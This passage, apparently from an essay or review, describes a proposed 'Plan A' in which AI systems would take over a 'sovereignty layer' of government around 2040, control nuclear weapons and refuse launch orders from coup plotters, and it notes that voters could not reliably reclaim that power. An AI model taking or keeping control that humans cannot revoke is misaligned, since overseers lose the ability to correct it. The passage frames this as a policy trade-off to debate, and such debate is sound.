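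Plan A has the clearest and strangest ending. Around 2040, once people are sure that AI is trustworthy, they would give it control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders would still make policy, but AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. That could protect people from human tyrants better than any court. It would also give AI systems a power that later electorates couldn't count on taking back, so before the handover, voters would need a say in what those systems will and won't obey.
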